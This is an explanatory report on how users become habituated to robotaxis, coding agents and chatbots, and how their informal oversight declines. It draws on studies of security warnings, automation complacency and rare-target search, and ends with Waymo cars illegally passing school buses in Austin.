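# How Quickly Users Get Used to Autonomous Systems, and What Happens to the Oversight They Provide

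## What informal oversight is and what habituation means

On a first trip in a robotaxi, a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel, a passenger may spend most of the ride watching the empty driver's seat. By the tenth trip, the same passenger may be looking at a phone, even if the car drives exactly as it did before. If the car then cuts across a cycle lane, the passenger will probably miss it and so will not report it. Something similar may happen to people who use driver assistance, chatbots or coding agents, which are programs that write and run software on a user's instructions. The question is whether first-hand experience of such systems removes people's wariness, how fast it does so, and whether they then notice and report fewer failures.

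User oversight matters because the companies behind these systems count on users to catch errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that chatbot providers tell users to check important answers, and that agents pause during their work to ask users for approval. The person who wanted a task done therefore also supervises it. The paper defines human oversight broadly, as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act makes such oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems and requires that overseers be able to stay alert to their own over-reliance.

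Formal oversight is checking by people or systems assigned to do it, such as safety drivers, auditors and regulators. Informal oversight is the noticing, intervening and reporting that users do without being appointed, trained or paid to. The deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use and is responsible for how it runs, gets this informal work for free and has little control over it. The work is also hard to replace, because some failures appear only in everyday use, in situations no auditor thought to test.

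### Noticing, intervening and reporting

Informal oversight consists of noticing a failure, intervening, and reporting it to someone who can fix it. Any one of these can fail while the others still work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which programmers often failed to notice defects they were free to fix. The 36 participants built small Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a planted failure, a harmless error that someone inserts deliberately to measure or maintain an overseer's attention. It was also a silent failure, one that produces no warning, crash or failed test, so someone has to look for it. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could edit the code or question the agent at any time, and in 65 of 71 attempts they made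 at least one check beyond the compulsory one. They still left the defect in place in 43 attempts, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

In four of those 43 attempts, though, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A robotaxi passenger who sees the car pick the wrong lane is even less able to intervene, because the wheel and brake are out of reach from the back seat.

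A person can also notice a failure and get away from it without telling anyone. *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes three choices for someone who encounters biased search results or a biased automated decision: do nothing, quit the platform, or report the incident, which "often feels pointless". Quitting works as an intervention for the person who quits, but the fault remains for everyone else.

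Users see a visible failure, such as a crash or a failed test, without having to look for it, so overseeing such failures depends little on noticing and much more on the other two acts. This makes a deployer's complaint figures hard to interpret. Reports may fall because the system has improved, because users have stopped looking, or because they still look but no longer bother to report problems.

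### Habituation in the strict sense

Psychologists use "habituation" more narrowly than people use "getting used to" something, which can mean several things at once. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus because the stimulus is repeated. *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard wording from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues: "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition expressly excludes weakening caused by tired muscles or dulled senses. A reasoned change of mind is also different from habituation.

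Habituation does not require a brain. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched but stops folding them if the touching continues.

Habituation is caused by repetition of a particular stimulus, so the response should return when the stimulus changes. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment with rats that had learned to switch on a light at the front of a chamber. Over half an hour, they responded less and less. When the experimenters moved the light to the rear, the rats responded more than they had at baseline, so fatigue does not explain the earlier decline.

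The response also recovers if the stimulus stops for a while, though often only partly. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* notes that some effects of repetition last for hours, days or weeks. A user may therefore come back from a holiday still less watchful than a new user.

Some of the best evidence on computer users concerns security warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in which 102 people installed phone apps over three weeks and saw about five permission warnings each weekday. They were told to refuse any app whose permissions included, for example, deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. At the start, participants refused 87% of the risky apps. That rate fell to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those whose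 warning looked different each time.

A new colour or animation does not show whether an app is safe, so the 21-point gap is hard to explain as a reasoned judgement about risk. Tiredness does not explain it well either, since both groups did the same work. Participants also still cared about the risky permissions, rating their concern at 6 out of 7 on average at the end. It is less clear whether the 11-point decline that remained even with changing warnings was slower habituation or something else.

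In a companion experiment, the same researchers tracked people's eye movements and brain activity over five working days. Attention to the warnings recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Vance and colleagues also stress that people are unaware of habituation, so asking them whether they have become less attentive will not reveal it. They distinguish habituation, a weakening response to a cue, from habit, a learned action that a cue triggers.

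Habituation to a warning is relatively easy to test because the warning looks the same each time and a researcher can redesign it for one group and not for another. An approval prompt, which is an agent's request for the user's permission before it takes an action, is similar, so the strict test should work there too. A robotaxi ride is harder to test because the street outside changes constantly and the repeated stimulus is not obvious. It may be the empty seat or the whole uneventful trip. Evidence that passengers watch less on later rides would be consistent with habituation but would not establish it. A user who switches on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking permission each time, has made a decision, whatever led up to it, and can no longer habituate to the prompts because they have stopped.

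### Telling habituation from its neighbours

A user who checks less may be habituated, but other descriptions can fit the same behaviour, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Term | Meaning | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A weakening response to a stimulus because of its repetition | Attention returns when the stimulus changes its look or place, though the risk is the same |
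| Fatigue | Tiredness from long or monotonous effort | Attention falls over a session and rest restores it; a new-looking stimulus does little |
| Calibrated trust | Reliance that matches how dependable the system is for the task at hand | Checking drops where the system does well, stays high where it fails, and rises on news of a fault |
| Complacency | Monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate and stakes warrant | The user misses failures that a sensible amount of checking would have caught |
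| Automation bias | Accepting a system's output in place of one's own search for evidence | People who see a wrong answer from the system look for less evidence, and err more, than people who work without it |

More than one row can apply to the same person. Habituation and fatigue are processes in the user, while calibrated trust and complacency are judgments about whether the user ends up watching the right amount, which nobody can make without knowing how often the system fails. A habituated passenger may happen to watch about the right amount, and careful but mistaken reasoning may lead a passenger to become complacent.

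Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator can trust a machine and still not use it, for example because there is no time to switch it on. So if passengers report more trust in a survey than they did before, that does not show that they watch the road less. Lee and See also consider how closely people's trust reflects differences between a system's functions. A driver who relies on a system the right amount on the motorway may rely on it just as much on city streets, where it does worse.

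According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On that account, using a phone in a robotaxi is part of the cause of complacency as well as a sign of it. Automation bias can occur the first time someone uses a system, as when a person accepts a chatbot's very first answer without looking anything up.

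Fatigue is the easiest of these to confuse with habituation, partly because of the common term "approval fatigue", which Mitchell and colleagues use for users who stop paying close attention to the prompts they approve. Those users could be tired, habituated, or both. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* distinguishes the two by reversibility, but a tired person also recovers after a night's sleep. Redesigning the prompt halfway through a session is a better test, for the same reason as moving the rats' light.

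In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came right after one with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This looks like habituation lifting and then setting in again, but participants may also have sensibly checked more carefully because the failure showed that the agent could be wrong. The second group had only six participants, so even the drop in attention is uncertain.

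### The two comparisons

Lower wariness is not in itself evidence of a problem. First-time users have almost no experience of the system and may well be too wary of it. Lee and See call this distrust, meaning trust that falls short of what the system can do. They mention paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. Their examples of the opposite error, overtrust, include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as avoiding both errors.

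A passenger who gripped the seat on the first ride and looks at a phone on the tenth may be correcting for too much caution at first. Watching has a drawback, as closing its leaflets does for *Mimosa*, which cannot photosynthesise well while they are shut and reopens them in the rain. Some people also choose to check less. One of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed would not use an AI's output directly in high-value work, but accepted it more readily when little was at stake.

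Every case therefore needs two comparisons, the first of which is between the same user early and late. Comparing frequent users with new ones is a poor substitute, because people frightened by the product have stopped using it and are missing from the frequent group. The two groups may also differ in skill. Among the 36 programmers, advanced ones fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Following the same people can also show whether they improve. These programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-round results.

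The other comparison is between how often the user checks the system and how often it fails. Suppose a passenger looks up half as often as they used to, but software updates have made the car ten times less likely to err. If the stakes are the same, the drop in watching is no evidence of complacency. If the car errs as often as ever, the drop might be evidence of complacency, though the passenger may have been watching more than necessary to begin with. The failure rate has to be measured without relying on users, for example through system logs, formal audits or planted failures, because otherwise a deployer whose users had stopped noticing failures would conclude that its system had become safer.

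Checking is not simple to measure either. Dissanayake and colleagues separate perceived oversight (how carefully people believe they checked) from behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). Time spent was a better guide to effective oversight than confidence, which was a poor one. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong.

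### Who the overseers are

The people doing this work have different obligations. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the person using it is still the driver and has a legal duty to watch the road. A robotaxi passenger is a customer with no such duty, so any watching they do is a favour to the company and to other road users. Glancing at a phone can be an offence for the driver and ordinary behaviour for the passenger. The driver's legal duty does not prevent habituation, because drivers do not notice it setting in.

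Programmers oversee coding agents by answering approval prompts while the agent works and by reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that a reviewer can accept, question or refuse. Many are accountable to an employer for the result, so oversight is part of their job, although few have been trained to do it. Chatbot users are mostly accountable only to themselves, and often nobody else sees the replies they rely on.

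Bystanders, such as a cyclist or a parent at a crossing, never chose to use the robotaxi and cannot stop it, but they may have the clearest view of what it does wrong. They can get used to driverless cars just by living on a street where the cars pass all day. They may also have no app for reporting a car.

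## Why people stop checking a machine that rarely fails

People can stop checking a reliable system because checking is no longer worth the time, because their attention is on something else, or because they no longer notice a prompt they have seen many times. All three can happen to the same person, but they develop at very different speeds, and different things get people to start checking again.

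### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to turn a pile of receipts into an expense report. Comparing the report with the receipts takes one minute. If a wrong figure gets through, sorting it out later takes 100 minutes. In general, a check pays only if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability of a failure as the user perceives it, d is the chance that a check finds a failure that is there, L is the loss that finding it avoids, and c is the cost of the check. If the check always finds the mistake (d = 1), it pays for as long as the user puts the chance of a mistake above 1 in 100.

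The user has to estimate p. A common estimate after n clean reports in a row is 1/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. It treats every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start, so a new user's estimate is 1/2. The estimate falls to 1/12 after ten clean reports and to 1/100 after 98, when checking takes as much time as it saves. After 99, checking takes more time than it saves. Most people would begin less pessimistically and stop sooner. Someone who starts at 1/50, and so uses 1/(n + 50), stops after 51 clean reports.

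This user has reasoned well, given the time they stand to lose. Suppose, though, that the accounts department does most of the work of fixing an error, leaving the user only 25 of the 100 minutes. Checking is then no longer worth the user's time after 24 clean reports, although it remains worth the combined time of the user and the department until the 98th. A robotaxi passenger is an extreme case, because if the car cuts across a cycle lane, nearly all of the harm falls on the cyclist.

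In practice, d, the share of failures that a check catches, is usually below 1. The programmers in the planted-defect experiment made extra checks in almost every attempt and still left most of the defects in place. If a check catches only half of the failures, then after 49 clean results checking is no longer worth the effort, even if the user bears the whole loss. Some of those "clean" results will also have been failures that the user missed, so the user's estimate of p, the failure rate, falls faster than it should.

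Long use may lower d further. Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. They draw on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. They also point out that agents produce plans, logs and intermediate results faster than users can meaningfully review them, which raises c. Their position paper gives reasons to expect these changes but does not measure their size in the same users over time.

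The inequality also leaves out the information a check provides. A user who stops checking still hears about visible failures but stops learning about silent ones. If they count every unexamined report as clean, their estimate of the error rate keeps falling without evidence. If an update then makes one report in twenty wrong, the expected loss is five minutes per report, and a one-minute check is well worth making again. But the user has no reason to think so until the accounts department complains. A user who thought ahead would therefore keep checking occasionally after the break-even point.

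*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) reaches a related result with an economic model of people who plan for different situations but can process only limited information. These people are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if the best action in it is unrelated to the best action in normal times, and if each person gains more from preparing when others prepare too. The first two conditions fit someone supervising a reliable machine, since the best action is nearly always to leave it alone. The third fits a banking system better than a passenger. The paper tries to explain why people were unprepared for the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima accident, so applying its model to robotaxis is an extrapolation.

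### What a clean record can prove

A passenger who has taken 50 robotaxi rides without incident has learned very little about how often the car fails, though they may feel that they have tested it thoroughly. If the car fails on a fraction p of rides, and rides are independent, the chance of 50 clean rides is (1 − p)^50, which drops to 5% when p is about 6%. So 50 clean rides rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 6%, or one ride in 17. Few people would have got into a car that they thought failed that often. For n clean rides, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

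A car that fails once in 10,000 rides will look perfect to 99.5% of the people who take 50 rides in it. A car a hundred times worse, failing once in 100 rides, will still look perfect to about 60% of them. To show from personal experience alone that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a passenger would need about 30,000 clean rides, which would take 41 years at two a day.

| Clean results so far | Estimated failure rate, 1/(n + 2) | Minutes gained per check, 100 at stake | Minutes gained per check, 25 at stake | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95%) |
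|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49 | 11.5 | any |
| 10 | 8.3% | 7.3 | 1.1 | 26% |
| 24 | 3.8% | 2.8 | −0.04 | 12% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 0.9 | −0.5 | 6% |
| 99 | 0.99% | −0.01 | −0.75 | 3% |
| 300 | 0.33% | −0.7 | −0.9 | 1% |

After 99 clean results, the user's best guess is that checking is no longer worthwhile. But the true failure rate could still be 3%, and at that rate each one-minute check would save three minutes on average.

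If 10,000 people each take 50 rides in the car that fails once in 10,000 rides, the company will see about 50 failures. Informal oversight of that car then depends on the roughly 50 people who experience them, and hardly any of them will have had an earlier bad ride to make them watchful. The other 9,950 may be right to relax, but their own rides don't give them good reason to. They would need pooled records, such as a regulator's crash data, to justify it.

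### Attention and competing tasks

Often the user is busy with something else and never decides whether to check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* traces complacency to this situation.

The classic experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions. In the main task set, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching missed malfunctions than those with the alternating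 one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be one of these experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, each shifting the pointer on one of four gauges away from its centre. The routine caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability. When it caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but had also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

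The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the group with changing reliability detected more malfunctions in all eleven that followed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. People who had worked with the constant routine then caught more malfunctions than before, but still did not reach the other group's level.

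The rarity of failures does not explain this, because the two groups' routines missed the same number of malfunctions on average. Within the constant group, people whose routine missed two malfunctions per block did about as badly as people whose routine missed seven, although those subgroups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that steady performance would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that forms when a person first meets a device and grows stronger each time the person encounters it in the same way. If that is right, a robotaxi that gives every passenger the same smooth ride is likely to produce this mindset.

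Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected malfunctions very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Poor eyesight or a confusing display therefore does not explain the missed malfunctions either. People missed them when they had other tasks to do at the same time, which is closer to the situation of a passenger answering messages or a programmer writing one piece of software while an agent works on another.

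But even the more reliable routine missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, while a robotaxi passenger may never experience a serious failure. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but the experiment did not test that.

### Rare targets

Research on visual search tests the effect of rarity more directly. Participants look at a series of crowded pictures and decide whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. People missed it 7% of the time when it was in half of the pictures, and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later studies that found the same pattern with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.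 Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also occurs in experts such as radiologists and airport screeners.

People may miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

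These results are troubling for oversight because participants missed the target even though they looked at each picture and gave an answer. So a deployer who sees users opening an agent's output or looking out of the car window cannot assume that they will notice a rare fault.

Psychologists separate two possible causes of missed targets. A person's sensitivity is how well they can tell a target from something harmless, and their criterion is how much evidence they need before they call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a large effect, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

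With a stricter criterion, a chatbot user would question a sentence only if it looked odder than it used to need to. This is partly sensible, because when mistakes are rare, most sentences that look slightly odd are correct, and questioning them all would waste a lot of time. But the user would also miss more of the mistakes that do occur.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every picture whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In one study of road hazards that they describe, the shift appeared only when people received feedback. A robotaxi passenger gets similar feedback from each ride that ends safely. The shift may be smaller in chatbot users who never learn whether an answer was right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more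 things as targets when real ones become scarce.

A newer explanation is that people's minds wander when there is little to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for the rest. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, and the target's rarity explained little beyond that.

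Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the whole cause, because their best statistical models outperformed the alternatives only slightly and two decades of other findings suggest a direct effect as well. When their participants' minds wandered, they missed more Ts and also reported more Ts that were not there, which suggests lower sensitivity. Caruso and colleagues, however, found no consistent drop in sensitivity across the combined studies. The difference may be partly because Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback. The criterion shift tends to be smaller without feedback, so mind wandering would account for more of the effect.

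Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people who rarely see a target answer faster, and that they catch many of their own misses if they can correct an answer they have just given. A programmer can often go back and do this, but a passenger usually cannot. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier studies, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display the person had not yet looked at. The paper's own remedy, planting targets for people to find, did help, mainly when the planted targets resembled the real ones.

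### Warnings that stop registering

The user with the expense reports needed 99 clean results before it made sense to stop checking, but habituation can set in before a user has learned anything about how often the system fails. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* reproduces the abstract of an early brain-imaging study, which reports that activity in the brain's visual-processing areas fell dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning.

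Researchers had to look inside the brain because behaviour alone doesn't show why someone dismisses a warning. The person may not have taken it in, or may have read it and decided that it didn't matter. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) notes that earlier work had only inferred habituation or measured it indirectly. In one study that Vance and colleagues review, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those later said this was because they saw warnings every day, which fits either explanation. Another study they review gives stronger evidence that people stop taking warnings in. Researchers showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message, and only 14% noticed immediately.

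Vance and colleagues adopt the explanation that the brain forms a mental model of a warning when a person first sees it, then automatically compares each later warning with that model. If the two match, the person responds less strongly and relies on the model instead of reading the screen.

Researchers can measure the effects of this process. The brain responds less to a familiar image, and the eyes settle on fewer points in it. Vance and colleagues took scans in their five-day experiment that were detailed enough to separate the effect of repetition from tiredness and dulled senses, which they could not have done by counting dismissed warnings.

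If matching is the cause, a warning that looks different should get attention again. The team had earlier tried 12 ways of varying a warning's appearance and found that four held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the box jiggle as it appeared, and making it zoom in. Warnings that kept changing in these ways slowed habituation in the laboratory, as measured by brain activity and eye movements, and they also worked in the field experiment with phone apps. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) adds that participants in the field experiment had to install and evaluate three apps a day for 15 days, so the effect lasted through fairly heavy exposure.

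Still, a new background colour only gets users to look at the request, and they must then judge it. In the university's account, Anderson also says that variations should not annoy people, and Vance advises designers to show as few warnings as possible.

Users may also be habituated before they start. Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who have tuned out ordinary notifications may also tune out security warnings that resemble them. If so, someone who has spent years dismissing cookie banners and update reminders may give little attention to a coding agent's first approval prompt. A deployer that measured the drop in attention from the first day of use would then underestimate the total loss, because some of it happened earlier.

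### The optimal-sampling objection

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, objected to the way researchers had diagnosed complacency. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, so the best strategy is to check each thing occasionally, and less often if it seldom needs attention. Even someone who does this perfectly will be looking elsewhere during some failures, so missing them does not prove complacency. In the flight simulation, a malfunction lasted ten seconds if the participant didn't catch it. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught only half of the malfunctions, but if every glance made their tracking worse, checking that often could still have been the best strategy.

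*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, finds the way with the lowest penalty, and compares it with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, so they were not dividing their attention optimally. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. This suggests that they were still learning how to divide their attention.

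The 1992 data give some reason to think that the people whose automation had constant reliability could have monitored it better without doing worse at their other tasks. The group with changing reliability caught far more malfunctions, yet it was no worse at tracking or fuel management and no slower to respond. With 24 participants, though, the study could have missed a small decline on those measures, and the researchers did not treat extra mental effort as a drawback. The sampling model also implies that the best strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability, which makes it harder to justify the gap between the groups as a sensible response to different machines.

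To find out whether people check a robotaxi or a coding agent often enough, researchers would have to record how often they look, using eye tracking or logs of what they open, as well as which failures they catch. They would also need an independent measure of the failure rate and an estimate of the time and effort each look takes. From these they could work out how often a user should look, but the answer depends on whose losses count. A passenger who never looks up may be making the right choice if only their own losses count, yet watching too little if a cyclist's injuries are included.

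Once a system has begun to fail more often, researchers could tell some users about the change and only redesign the prompts for others. The news should increase checking among people who had sensibly checked less because failures were rare. The redesign should increase it among people who had grown so used to the prompts that they no longer noticed them. Users who still checked too little after being clearly told that the failure rate had risen would be complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense.

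## Robotaxi passengers and the school-bus failures in Austin

People who have ridden in a robotaxi trust it more than people who have not, and part of that trust seems to form during the first trip. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which measure how confident or comfortable people feel but not how often they look up at the road. The surveys can therefore show that people become less wary, but not that they miss more failures. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, provide some evidence about who notices failures, because they filmed robotaxis breaking the law whether or not anyone was paying attention.

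### Trust after a ride

In July 2023 the market-research company J.D. Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. J.D. Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* reports that 47% of riders gained trust during a ride, 51% kept their already high trust and 2% lost trust. If half of the respondents were riders, that 2% would be about four people.

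J.D. Power describes the riders as early adopters of new technology, and about half of them had little wariness to begin with. The 47% who reported more trust are more informative, although they were judging the change in hindsight. Their extra trust need not have come from a high opinion of the driving, since nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders did not think a robotaxi drove any better than a human.

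J.D. Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) surveyed 773 people in five cities with robotaxis and 3,000 people nationwide. It found that 76% of riders were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 34% of people in the same cities who had only seen robotaxis and 20% of the general population without robotaxi experience. J.D. Power takes these gaps as a sign that experience builds trust, but people who are already confident are more likely to choose to ride.

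That choice alone could produce the gap between riders and non-riders within the cities. Suppose that 36 of 75 people feel confident about robotaxis before a service opens, and that nobody changes their mind afterward. If 19 of the 36 confident people and 6 of the other 39 take a ride, then 19 of the 25 riders (76%) and 17 of the 50 non-riders (34%) will be confident. Those percentages match J.D. Power's figures.

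The example works only if almost half of the people were confident at the start, compared with 20% of the general population. So self-selection is probably not the whole explanation, unless people in those five cities were already unusually keen on the technology. Surveying the same people before and after their first ride would give a clearer answer. J.D. Power added Austin to its 2026 edition and expanded its questions on the first ride, but it sells the data to clients such as robotaxi operators and insurers.

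The Pew Research Center found a similar gap when it surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Among those who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% among those who had not (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Self-selection is a problem here too. Even so, about six in ten riders did not report that much comfort, so many people evidently still have some reservations after a ride.

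### What passengers do during the ride

Video is more direct evidence of passengers' attention than a survey. In 2018 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released about 40 seconds of footage of customers in Phoenix taking their first rides with nobody in the driver's seat. Edelstein writes in *Waymo Video Shows Riders Already Getting Used to Self-Driving Cars* that passengers seemed nervous when they saw the empty seat but soon yawned, took out their phones or zoned out, and that one fell asleep.

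These passengers had signed up to ride in Waymo's cars with a human backup driver, so only the empty driver's seat was new to them. Their nervousness fits habituation in the strict sense, but it was also a sensible reaction to losing the backup driver. They calmed down after only a few uneventful minutes, which is harder to explain as reasoning from experience.

The footage is weak evidence, though. A Waymo employee and a camera operator were in the car, which may have reassured the passengers, and Waymo chose which reactions to include. The customers had also signed nondisclosure agreements that limited what they could tell the press. The video shows that a passenger can fall asleep on a first driverless ride, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

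Deng and He (2026) offer a less selective account from China in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*. They interviewed 18 riders aged 19 to 29, who had taken anywhere from one ride to more than 100, and took 22 rides themselves. Riders saw the car as a semi-private space and felt freer to do personal things than they would with a driver present. Some were anxious about having less control, while others thought robotaxis were safer than human drivers because the cars drove cautiously and obeyed the law.

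One rider liked not having to worry that the driver would be distracted by a phone. Passengers in an ordinary taxi have a reason to keep an eye on the driver, but this rider had no driver to watch. That kind of relaxation isn't habituation, because it needs no repetition and could begin on the first ride. Deng and He interviewed each person only once, and 12 of the 18 had taken five rides or fewer, so their study cannot show how attention changes between the first ride and the fiftieth.

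In their own notes, Deng and He describe a car that kept reminding a researcher to buckle up but set off before the researcher had done so. The researcher caught this failure while keeping a diary of each ride for the study. An ordinary passenger might have let it pass, and Deng and He remark that riders rarely documented their experiences, even after several trips.

### Why the public has not followed

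Public comfort with self-driving vehicles has barely changed as robotaxis have spread, even if riding in one builds trust. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a comfort index of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. The latest figure comes from 2,898 vehicle owners. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so people learned more about the technology without becoming more comfortable with it.

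The flat index does not contradict the rider surveys, because only 5% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew. Even if riding caused the entire 35-point gap between riders and non-riders, it would raise the national share of adults who are very comfortable by less than two percentage points. In the same survey, 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car.

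The people who are still wary are therefore mostly outside the cars, while those who can rate a ride in the app generally trust the car most. J.D. Power also found that only 31% of people had high trust in self-driving vehicles for transporting children, compared with 54% for collecting food, so a failure near a school bus involves the kind of risk that worries the public most.

### A regular rider with less to report

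In a 2021 interview that Waymo published on its blog, Ben Henderson, a regular customer in Arizona, said he used to report "wonky driving behavior", such as hesitations and jerky movements. As the car improved, he found "not much to report anymore" and began suggesting new features and shorter waits instead.

Henderson's explanation is that the car got better. The faults he used to report support this, because they were jerks, which a passenger can feel while looking at a phone. He would probably have noticed if they had continued as before. He could still have got used to small jerks and stopped thinking they were worth reporting. He had also joined as an early tester and become a self-described "missionary" for autonomous driving, which may have made him more forgiving.

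A passenger could more easily miss a subtler fault, such as a robotaxi slowing for a school bus and then driving past it, because the ride may feel no different from ordinary traffic. If Henderson's reports of such faults had fallen, inattention would be a more plausible explanation. Waymo would have to compare his reports with its logs of the same trips to tell whether the car had improved or he had become less attentive.

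Henderson also said that the friends and colleagues he took for rides were sceptical at first, quickly became comfortable and then seemed unimpressed. His account fits the idea that wariness fades within a ride or two, but he is an enthusiastic customer whom the company chose to interview.

### How the school-bus failures came to light

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off on an undivided two-lane road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta broke that rule. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street and stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side. It passed close to children who were getting off and went by the bus's extended stop arm, a folding stop sign.

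The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its table of known incidents listed only that case, with none under its own defects office or the manufacturer. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator concluded that similar earlier incidents were very likely.

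News of the Atlanta incident led the Austin Independent School District to check footage from its bus cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the footage showed Waymo cars illegally passing the district's buses 20 times since the first week of classes in August 2025. In several recordings, the cars kept accelerating past buses while students were getting on or off. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that the district's own bus drivers had not notified it of any of the passes.

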